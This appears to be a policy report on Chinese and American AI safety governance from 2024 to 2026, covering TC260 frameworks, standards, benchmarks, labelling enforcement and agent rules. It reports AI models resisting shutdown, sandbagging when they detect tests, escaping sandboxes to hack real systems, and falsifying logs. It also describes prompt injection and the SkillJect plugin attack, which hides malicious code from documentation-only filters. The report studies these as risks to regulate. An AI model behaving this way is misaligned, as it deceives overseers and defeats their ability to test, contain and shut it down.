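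The American centre kept its access but could say much less in public. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order on classified testing, and it had still not resumed in November. Officials at the centre were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited by ABC News. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials. Supporters of the change expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. But buyers, researchers and legislators cannot use secret results to check a company's claims. The British institute also keeps much of its research private. Secrecy is justified for the details of a weapons test, but less so for a general finding that a model's safeguards failed.

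British critics now want to add legal powers to the country's testing expertise. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. It also notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of sale in its own market, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all, and would probably volunteer less than it does now. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for the right to see a model, which only formalises what companies have already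 agreed to do. A power to block a model is harder to use well, because tests often cannot establish how dangerous the model is.

The institutes have given their governments staff who know how to test models for dangerous abilities, along with several years of practice in doing so, which a law alone could not provide. China's CAC, by contrast, could block a chatbot but barely tested it for such abilities. Chinese standards bodies began adding the related risks to their documents in 2024.

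## 2024 to 2026: China writes misuse and loss of control into its safety standards

In July 2024 the Central Committee of China's Communist Party held its Third Plenum, which usually sets economic and administrative policy for the next several years. The plenum's decision called for a system to supervise AI safety. That clause is in a passage on public safety, next to disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity, while generative AI appears in a separate passage on managing the internet. On paper, the party had begun to treat AI as a possible cause of disasters as well as a source of unwanted content.

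The decision instructed officials, not companies, and did not explain what the system should contain. Xi Jinping was a little more specific in April 2025, when he asked for monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response at a study session of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, the AI researcher who briefed the session, warned that summer that people could lose control of AI through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

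The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, repeated Xi's wording in March 2026. It calls for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" throughout AI's life cycle, as translated in AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. The only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. China already had rules on all three, though a five-year plan can reasonably avoid detail.

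In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said there that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI development, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Two weeks later Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

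### Three versions of a framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, did the technical work. It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first version's stated aim was to promote "consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and researchers, according to the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

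None of the three versions is binding. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 are technical documents of the committee. The Carnegie Endowment reads Version 2.0 as a guide to how Chinese experts think and a possible preview of future standards. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators may still use Version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

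All three versions divide risks into the same categories. *Inherent* risks come from the technology itself, such as false answers or poisoned training data. *Application* risks come from its use, for example in fraud or cyberattacks. *Derivative* risks are wider effects on society, from lost jobs to AI that escapes human control. The versions differ mainly in detail:

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
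|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Three broad categories | Same categories, more examples | Agents and robots become separate entries |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk and three criteria | Five levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow |
| Technical measures | General countermeasures | Adversarial training, watermarks and kill switches, among others | More emphasis on testing, identifying AI content and tracing faults |
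| Guidance | General advice to developers, providers and users | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage from research to use | Separate guidance for developing models and for building, running and using applications, plus an appendix on agents |
| Loss of control | A possible future scenario | The same scenario, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Adds reported cases of models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |

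In the preface to version 2.0, the drafters said that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" within a year (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). One reason was the arrival of powerful reasoning models. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a comparison of the first two versions in the newsletter Geopolitechs, also lists agents and small open-source models as reasons.

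### Loss of control

Framework 1.0 said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0 added the "leap" and the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Standard reports that a commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as something models already do. One box lists cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script and continued a task after the user had told them to stop. Some deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions when they detected a test. Others exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out and hacked real systems to raise their scores.

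The box does not identify the models or the reports, so readers cannot check the cases from it. But the last case resembles the attack on Hugging Face, and a Chinese model has since done something similar. In August 2026, researchers said, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 lists such behaviour among the inherent risks, next to false answers, and notes that it challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluation. This is a serious problem for a regime that relies on tests. Suppose a regulator restricted any model that solved more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that could solve 80 percent, but recognised the test and solved only 40 percent, would escape the restriction. A longer test of the same kind would not help, because the model could still deliberately fail enough tasks to stay below the limit. The regulator would need other evidence,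 such as records of what the model did when it had no sign of being tested.

The preface to 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement. It says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic risks. But 3.0 makes innovation the "first priority", and its principles don't call for developers to slow down. Its remedies are laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response.

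### Misuse and open weights

Version 1.0, from 2024, listed the danger that AI could help malicious people acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and version 2.0 kept it. Other Chinese policy documents have been narrower. The government's arms-control white paper of late 2025 raised the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but did not address other AI-related weapons risks or cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. By September 2026 the CAC was also warning about AI and biology, the newsletter reported.

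Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks more fully and describes three ways AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. People without technical skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against software that adapts. An agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a system that stands in its way. In this case misuse and loss of control overlap, since nobody intended the attack.

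Version 3.0 criticises both closed and open-weight release. With a closed model, one company designs the safety mechanisms, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it may remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

A regulator could reduce the first of these faults by requiring a company to let auditors in. No similar remedy works for the second after release, so open-weight models have to be checked beforehand. Chinese officials have reasons to hesitate over such checks, because open weights are a strength of the country's AI industry and are also useful to defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July attack after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

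### Grading risks

Under version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, an AI risk can be low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 keeps these criteria and adds that safety measures should match the grade.

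The intelligence criterion could matter most for frontier models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover, for example, a shopping chatbot with 20 million users, but exempt a coding agent that 200 engineers use inside the company that built it. Under the framework's criteria, the agent could receive a high grade despite its few users. For that to happen, officials would need a way to measure intelligence and a rule that attaches duties to the result.

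TC260 has begun drafting a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. The word "applications" in its title suggests that it will grade uses of AI, an approach that would suit a hospital or a bank better than a model under development.

The appendix on agents in version 3.0 is more practical. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column in OhmyNews, compares it to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, requires a person to approve risky operations, and cancels an agent's credentials when retiring it. Version 3.0 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials where a company can test a new product with some protection from liability.

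### How a framework becomes a standard

An aim such as "preventing loss of control" can't be tested without a standard. In January 2025, TC260 published its AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a list of the standards it planned to write to implement the first framework. According to AI Safety in China (2025), the plans included frontier risks, but the first national AI security standards, which TC260's drafters completed that spring, still dealt with current harms. One of these standards was GB/T 45654, which covers public chatbots.

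The main text of that standard had even dropped the request about deceptive models and biological weapons that appeared in its predecessor. So a risk can appear in a technical document without being included in the tests companies have to pass.

On 20 March 2026 TC260 created a working group for AI safety, WG9. Previously, a special group that also handled other new technologies, such as quantum computing, had done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from the emergency-response centre CNCERT/CC, MIIT's research academy CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. AI Safety in China reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

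The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April are closer to existing products:

- classifying and grading AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- AI services that imitate people;
- agent safety;
- guardrails, the filters and controls around a model;
- data security and personal information.

The list has no separate items for biological misuse or tests for dangerous abilities. It does not exclude frontier risks, since work on guardrails could cover requests for help with weapons, and work on agents could cover models that resist shutdown. The people who write each standard decide whether to cover them. In April TC260 had not yet revised the Standards System to match Framework 2.0, and version 3.0 has since added more to implement.

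In September 2025 TC260 also issued a non-binding emergency response guide for providers of generative AI. According to AI Safety in China, the guide consists mainly of procedures and mentions frontier risks only briefly. Since 2017, China's national plan for cybersecurity incidents has used four grades, from "general" to "especially major", which partly determine which authorities lead the response. This scale suits outages and data leaks because officials can estimate the damage, but a model that has copied itself to an outside server might need the fastest response even if it has done no damage yet.

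### What state-backed testers have published

CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safe use. The new one adds "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance.

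The published results cover much less. During 2025 CAICT reported only on false answers and the security of coding models, which was narrower than its 2024 plan. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. This suggests that a system can do well on the content tests that Chinese regulators know best and still carry out a harmful instruction.

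CAICT has usually withheld the names of the systems it tests, so buyers cannot use the results to avoid weak products, though a developer may learn how its own product did. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when it would test for the other frontier risks.

Another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced a separate benchmark on 13 July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was still recruiting companies and experts, with applications due the next day. It had no results to publish. The plan combines automated stress tests with human review and covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

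The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 also covers 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark probably tests compliance with that existing chatbot standard more systematically. That would improve enforcement, and the simulated attacks would show how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. Unlike CAICT's plan, the centre's announced list does not include loss of control or a model's ability to help with weapons.

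Chinese officials acknowledge gaps even in the ordinary tests. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Both their institutions helped to draft 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

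### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI, the consultancy that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, runs its own tests of advanced models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The main finding of its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the newsletter.

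On 19 July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference and reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) gives the number of models it had monitored since the start of the year as 47, from around the world. Concordia drew attention to four developments:

- Models can find software flaws by themselves, and could go on to attack.
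- AI has begun to improve itself recursively, which may produce behaviour that nobody expects.
- Agents are bringing AI into the software of banks, hospitals and factories.
- AI has cut some cycles of research from years to days, which leaves people less time to review the results.

Better safeguards in May are compatible with a higher risk index in July. For example, a model could be capable of 20 out of 100 dangerous tasks and refuse half of the requests for them, so an attacker would get help with 10. Its successor could be capable of 80 and refuse three-quarters, so the attacker would get help with 20 even though the safeguards had improved. This example is an illustration, not Concordia's formula.

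Part of the severalfold rise may come from new tests or a new scoring method, because it appeared together with a new version of the platform. Separating that effect from a real change would require retesting old models under the new method. The index also doesn't measure the probability of an accident. Concordia is outside the government, and no company has to act on its results. For a Chinese regulator, the monitoring is mainly useful as evidence that an organisation in China can already run regular comparisons of frontier risks.

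### Content control or frontier safety

One reading of these years is that Chinese officials still mainly regulate content and confine frontier risks to speeches and annexes. The duties companies must meet support this reading. The filing test for public chatbots, for example, mostly concerns what they write. Late in 2025 a state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

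Even the frameworks give only part of their space to frontier risks. Version 3.0 also covers threats to the state's ideology, the narrowing of what people read and the loss of cultural diversity, and it lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the inherent risks of AI. An official could therefore spend years faithfully carrying out the framework without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

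The other reading is that frontier risk has become a regulatory aim and that China is following its usual order, in which the party sets a goal, a committee writes a technical document, and standards and rules come later. Chatbot testing also began with a technical document. The frameworks' sections on frontier risk have become more concrete each year, and the head of a laboratory that studies these risks now chairs the group that writes the standards. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them.

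The evidence supports the second reading of what the leadership and its technical advisers want, and the first reading of what companies had to do in late 2026. Statements of concern, however frequent, cannot close the gap between the two. A published test for dangerous abilities with a pass mark, or a standard that obliges developers to run one, would be much stronger evidence.

The gap may close first for agents. Chinese standard-setters have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the world's first. Nobody could sell a product that failed it. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's 90-page study of agents deals mostly with immediate problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Officials can justify those controls by pointing to accidents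 that agents already cause, without first agreeing on how likely a future AI is to escape human control.

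## 2025 to 2026: China enforces labelling and adds rules for ethics review, companions and agents

The CAC was also dealing with viewers' difficulty in telling which videos were real. The deep synthesis provisions had required labels since January 2023 but did not specify what a label should look like or what a platform should do with an unlabelled file. Two documents issued in early 2025 added these details. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, issued on 28 February, sets the form of the labels. The labelling measures, dated 7 March, set out who must add, check and preserve them (AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) has the English text). Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

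The CAC and its partner agencies also published rules for the codes that identify each provider. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, regulators issued the technical texts together with the measures because vague rules without practical guidance had frustrated companies.

### One video from creation to reposting

If a user in Chengdu asks an app for a one-minute video of a fictional doctor recommending a herbal tea, the company that runs the app must put a visible notice at an edge or corner of the opening frame. The notice must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthetic", and it must stay up for at least two seconds. Its characters must be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. Notices in the middle and at the end are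 optional, so the other 58 seconds may run without one. Under the standard, the notice for a sound recording can be spoken or can be the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The company must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the video. A field marked "AIGC" records that the content is AI-generated, along with the company's name or code and a unique number for the video. The field also has space for a digital signature, which can reveal tampering. The measures encourage digital watermarks, signals hidden in the picture itself, but GB 45438-2025 does not require them.

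When the user saves the video, the file must still carry the visible notice. Under Article 9 of the measures, however, the company may supply a copy without the notice if the user asks for one and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep logs of this for at least six months. Article 9 covers only the visible label, so the hidden one should remain. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* argues that officials enforce the labelling rules poorly. It mentions that ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 attracted users partly with watermark-free downloads, though these can be legal under Article 9.

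The user then uploads the video to a short-video platform and must declare that AI made it. The platform has to check for itself as well:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible notice or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

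In each case the platform adds its own name and a number to the metadata. An investigator who has the file can trace it to the platform and, if the original label survived, to the app.

The label is most likely to disappear when someone else reposts the video. A screen recording is a new file without the original metadata, and if the reposter also cuts the first two seconds or crops the corner, the visible notice is gone too. The next platform then depends on the reposter's honesty and its own detection software. Other videos have no label to begin with, because someone made them by running a downloaded open-weight model on a home computer, or received an unlabelled copy under Article 9. That person may not declare that the video is AI-generated.

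The measures forbid maliciously deleting, altering or hiding labels, or offering tools for doing so. Malice is hard to prove against someone who recorded their screen because it was the easiest way to share a clip.

Detection can repair some of these breaks, but it also flags genuine videos. For example, a platform might receive 10 million videos a day, of which 500,000 are AI-made and have lost their labels. Software that catches 90 percent of them would flag 450,000. If it also wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other 9.5 million, it would mark 190,000 genuine videos as suspected AI, about three in ten of its warnings. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the false warnings but miss more AI-made videos.

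### What officials have counted

The CAC enforces the rules mainly through campaigns lasting a few months, in which its local offices and the platforms search for violations. It launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2025, according to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that a second campaign followed in the spring of 2026, with the Ministry of Public Security among the participants. That campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

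| Reported | Action | Accounts penalised | Items removed | Products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2025 campaign, first phase | nearly 3,700 | over 960,000 | over 3,500 |
| February 2026 | Drive against unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | over 543,000 | not given |
| May 2026 | Accounts with unlabelled AI content | over 98,000 | not given | not given |
| September 2026 | 2026 campaign to date | over 49,000 | over 5.61 million | over 2,400 |

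The figures come, in order, from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026), the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The OECD item is a machine-written summary.

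These are all official counts, and they do not form a series. The 98,000 accounts reported in May are twice the campaign total reported in September, so the two figures must cover different actions or periods. Only the February and May rows separate missing labels from other offences. The rise from 960,000 items to 5.61 million could result from more violations, a longer search or better detection software.

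Local enforcement also affects the national totals. By 12 June 2025 Shanghai alone had removed over 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national figures published later that month used the same definitions, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the items and three-quarters of the products. This more likely reflects the many platforms headquartered there and an especially active regulator than a concentration of China's AI misuse in the city.

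On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the character-chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible, but gave no details of the penalties, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*. The Hong Kong news agency etnet reported that officials cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 measures on generative AI as well as the labelling measures. The labelling measures contain no penalties of their own, so regulators have to rely on other laws to impose them.

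ByteDance is one of the companies best able to comply, and the rules had been in force for almost eight months. The case therefore supports ChinaTalk's complaint about weak enforcement in the first months, though it also shows that the CAC was willing to publicly criticise a national champion.

Regulators can take a smaller firm's whole product offline. In September 2026 the CAC published the case of a Sichuan company whose chatbot and image generator ran inside WeChat. The service had no visible labels, metadata labels or labels on exported files, and regulators ordered it offline. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, interprets this as a warning that poor labelling can lead directly to removal. But the company had also skipped its security assessment, so the case does not establish that missing labels alone would have led to removal.

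### Whether viewers see the labels

In May 2026 the CAC required video platforms to make uploaders choose one of six statements before publishing: fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or no label needed. Twelve large platforms had been trying the system since March. In early June a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV tested all twelve. Ten enforced the requirement, while the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let the reporter publish without choosing a statement.

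The test shows whether a platform asks the question, but a user can still answer falsely. The categories also overlap. The video of an imaginary doctor recommending herbal tea is both AI-generated and marketing, but the rule requires the uploader to choose only one category. In July, the CAC confirmed that platforms had acted against badly labelled videos, and China News Service ran a headline asking who was hiding the AI labels on mass-produced "virtual experts".

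Platforms have also added their own measures. TMTPost (2026) reported that Xiaohongshu, a social network known abroad as RedNote, announced in February 2026 that it would label AI content that its software detected, show undeclared AI posts to fewer people and punish users who post tutorials on removing labels. The threat of a smaller audience gives creators a reason to declare AI content.

A proper test would involve uploading a known set of AI videos, with and without intact metadata, and counting how many receive a label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit of this type outside China. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label synthetic content. Labelling was inconsistent even on the best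 platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platforms under EU law, notes that little systematic, independent evidence exists on how platforms carry out labelling. The public evidence on Chinese platforms consists mainly of official counts and press tests like CCTV's, which do not give the share of AI videos that viewers see with a label.

A label also has to influence the person who sees it. In October 2026 the newspaper *Workers' Daily* described videos of poor boys called "Xiaohai", who cried to the camera about their hard lives. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and one travelled alone by train to visit a boy who did not exist. The paper asked in its headline why an "AI-generated" label still fails to stop false information. The standard may be part of the reason, because a two-second notice in a corner suits attentive viewers with good eyesight, while swindlers target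 people who are more likely to miss it.

### Ethics review before a project starts

Labels apply to finished content, while a separate set of trial measures requires organisations to examine AI research before it begins. According to AI Safety in China, MIIT and nine other bodies jointly released the final text on 2 April 2026. The measures cover research and development in China that may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, or the environment.

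Companies, universities and research institutes that develop AI must set up ethics committees. The final text removed the draft's qualifier "where conditions permit", which would have let many avoid the requirement. An organisation can also pay an outside service centre to do the review. The reviewers consider whether the project benefits people and treats them fairly, whether people can control and understand the system, who is accountable for it, and how it protects privacy.

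The measures set out general, simplified, expert and emergency procedures, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules*. The general and simplified ones take place within the organisation or its service centre. The emergency procedure is for urgent work, for which China's general rules on science ethics, issued in 2023, set a usual limit of 72 hours. Expert review adds a second examination by outside specialists. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists the projects that need it:

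- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health;
- models and applications that can shape public opinion or steer "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

A service centre may carry out either the first review or the expert review of a project, but not both, so it cannot approve its own work. The rule does not remove the pressure on a company's internal committee, whose members may have to tell their employer to stop a profitable project.

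Expert review is most likely to miss the models that concern frontier-safety specialists. A company that builds an agent to write code and find software flaws for its own engineers would need a committee, because the measures cover research. But the agent does not shape public opinion, and officials would have to decide whether it operates in a setting where safety is at risk. The company's own committee might be the only body to examine it. A public chatbot clearly belongs in the second category, but a project already approved by the regulator in its field can skip expert review. If officials accept the CAC's filing as such an approval, expert review will add little to it.

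CAICT and another state institute plan standards for reviewers' skills and for assessing ethical risks, so it is still partly undecided how strict the system will be. CAICT has also signalled that it may open a review service centre, in which case it would be selling a service whose standards it helps to write.

### Companions

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on services that imitate people. The rules took effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and excludes tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. It covers an app that plays a boyfriend, but probably not a friendly customer-service bot.

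Some of the disclosure rules come from the labelling standard, which requires a chat service that could be mistaken for a person to keep a notice on the screen throughout the conversation, either near the messages or at a fixed place such as the top or bottom of the window. This is stricter than the rule for videos, which requires a label for two seconds. It is also easier to enforce, because the notice is part of the app's interface and copying a message does not remove it for others.

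Dependence is harder to regulate, since a user who talks to a companion every evening may be lonely, addicted or just enjoying it. The December draft proposed that providers watch for signs of excessive dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The two-hour reminder is easy to check but treats all users alike. Watching for signs of dependence could identify the users who need help, but providers would have to analyse private conversations.

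The draft required a human employee to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final text softened this duty, requiring providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, the original duty would be difficult for companies to carry out at scale. A drawback of the change is that the person contacted may be far away, may not answer or may be the cause of the distress.

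The agencies made the rules for children stricter. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships. They need a parent's consent for users under 14, and must offer separate modes for different age groups instead of the single mode in the draft. They may not generate content that could lead minors to imitate dangerous acts or develop extreme emotions.

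A ban on AI partners for minors works only if the provider knows which users are minors. Checking identity documents at registration would stop a 15-year-old who uses her own phone, but not one who uses her mother's account. Estimating age from a user's writing would catch some of these cases, but would again involve analysing private messages.

### OpenClaw and the policy on agents

Companions mainly influence people through conversation, whereas agents can change files, send messages and spend money. Debate about agents grew quickly in China in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers or on rented cloud servers. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the emergency-response centre CNCERT described several dangers, including *prompt injection*, in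 which someone hides an instruction in a web page, such as one to send saved passwords to a stranger. An agent that reads the page may obey the instruction as if its owner had written it.

A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after Chinese users' nickname for OpenClaw. AI Safety in China reports that the topic passed a million views on Xiaohongshu. CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal. These texts are advisory and did not oblige anyone to stop using OpenClaw.

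CNCERT had also warned about malicious plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. *SkillJect*, an experiment the newsletter summarises, supports the warning. The researchers hid harmful code in the helper scripts of plugins for coding agents and put harmless-looking instructions in the documentation, so a safety filter that reads only the documentation would miss the attack. The attacks succeeded 95 percent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 percent when the researchers inserted the malicious instruction directly.

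In May 2026 the government followed the warnings with a policy on agents in general. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes two tiers. In high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety, agents will be subject to mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. In low-risk fields, companies will regulate themselves. Users must keep the final decision and be able to see what an agent does, and the policy prohibits algorithms that cause addiction or exploit consumers. The government also plans a national platform that will give each agent a digital identity so officials can trace it.

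The headline calls these "regulations", but the article also uses "blueprint" and "guidelines". The text seems to be a policy document, which would not by itself bind companies. The agencies would still have to write the filing procedure, the mandatory standards and the recall rules into binding texts. The policy also promotes agents. It aims for 70 percent adoption in major industries by 2027, lists 19 encouraged uses and supports government purchases. The officials who will decide which agents are high-risk therefore also have a target for increasing the use of agents.

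Binding rules already apply to some agents. An agent that generates text or images for the public comes under the 2023 measures and the labelling rules, and regulators have interpreted "provider" broadly. HexCode describes a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites that let visitors use several other companies' models. The company had trained none of them, but the regulator still warned it for not doing a security assessment.

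A recall could work well for a hospital's agent that runs on the supplier's servers, since the supplier can switch it off or replace it overnight. OpenClaw can't be recalled this way because many people run copies on their own machines. This is probably why the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind the 2024 company commitments, has concentrated on cloud companies. These companies host many of the copies and can refuse unsafe settings, but they have no influence over copies on home computers.

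The requirement that users be able to see what an agent does is weakened if the agent can falsify its logs. A study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, also covered by AI Safety in China, tested ten advanced models as agents in dilemmas where they could finish a task only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten had misconduct rates above 65 percent. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified their logs and hid their errors. An oversight rule for high-risk fields would therefore need records that the agent cannot edit.

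### When a false answer leads to court

Besides relying on regulators, people who have suffered harm can sue. In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court, a man had asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued the company behind it.

The court first decided that the promise did not bind the company. A chatbot has no legal personality under Chinese law, so it cannot make a contract for itself, and nothing indicated that the company had authorised it to make offers. The court then classified the chatbot as a service, whose provider is normally liable only if at fault. Under the Civil Code, producers of defective products are liable even if they were careful. The court reasoned that ordinary text is not highly dangerous, that a provider cannot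 foresee or fully control each answer, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

Fault depends on the care that a provider owes. As the court described it, a provider must strictly check for content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable, though it need not guarantee that they are true. The company had displayed warnings and used a technique that lets the model consult retrieved documents before it answers. The user also failed to prove that the mistake caused him a loss, and the court dismissed his claim.

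This standard gives companies a reason to follow the labelling rules and technical standards, because compliance helps show that they took care and non-compliance can count against them. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan after its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero protected by copyright. The company's failings included the lack of a complaints channel, warnings to users and clear labels on the pictures.

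Under the fault standard, a harmed user would have to find out which safeguards other companies use and show that the defendant had fallen behind, which is hard because the companies hold most of the evidence. Product liability would spare the user that task, but it would also make providers pay for errors that no company yet knows how to prevent, which might lead the provider of a free chatbot to withdraw it.

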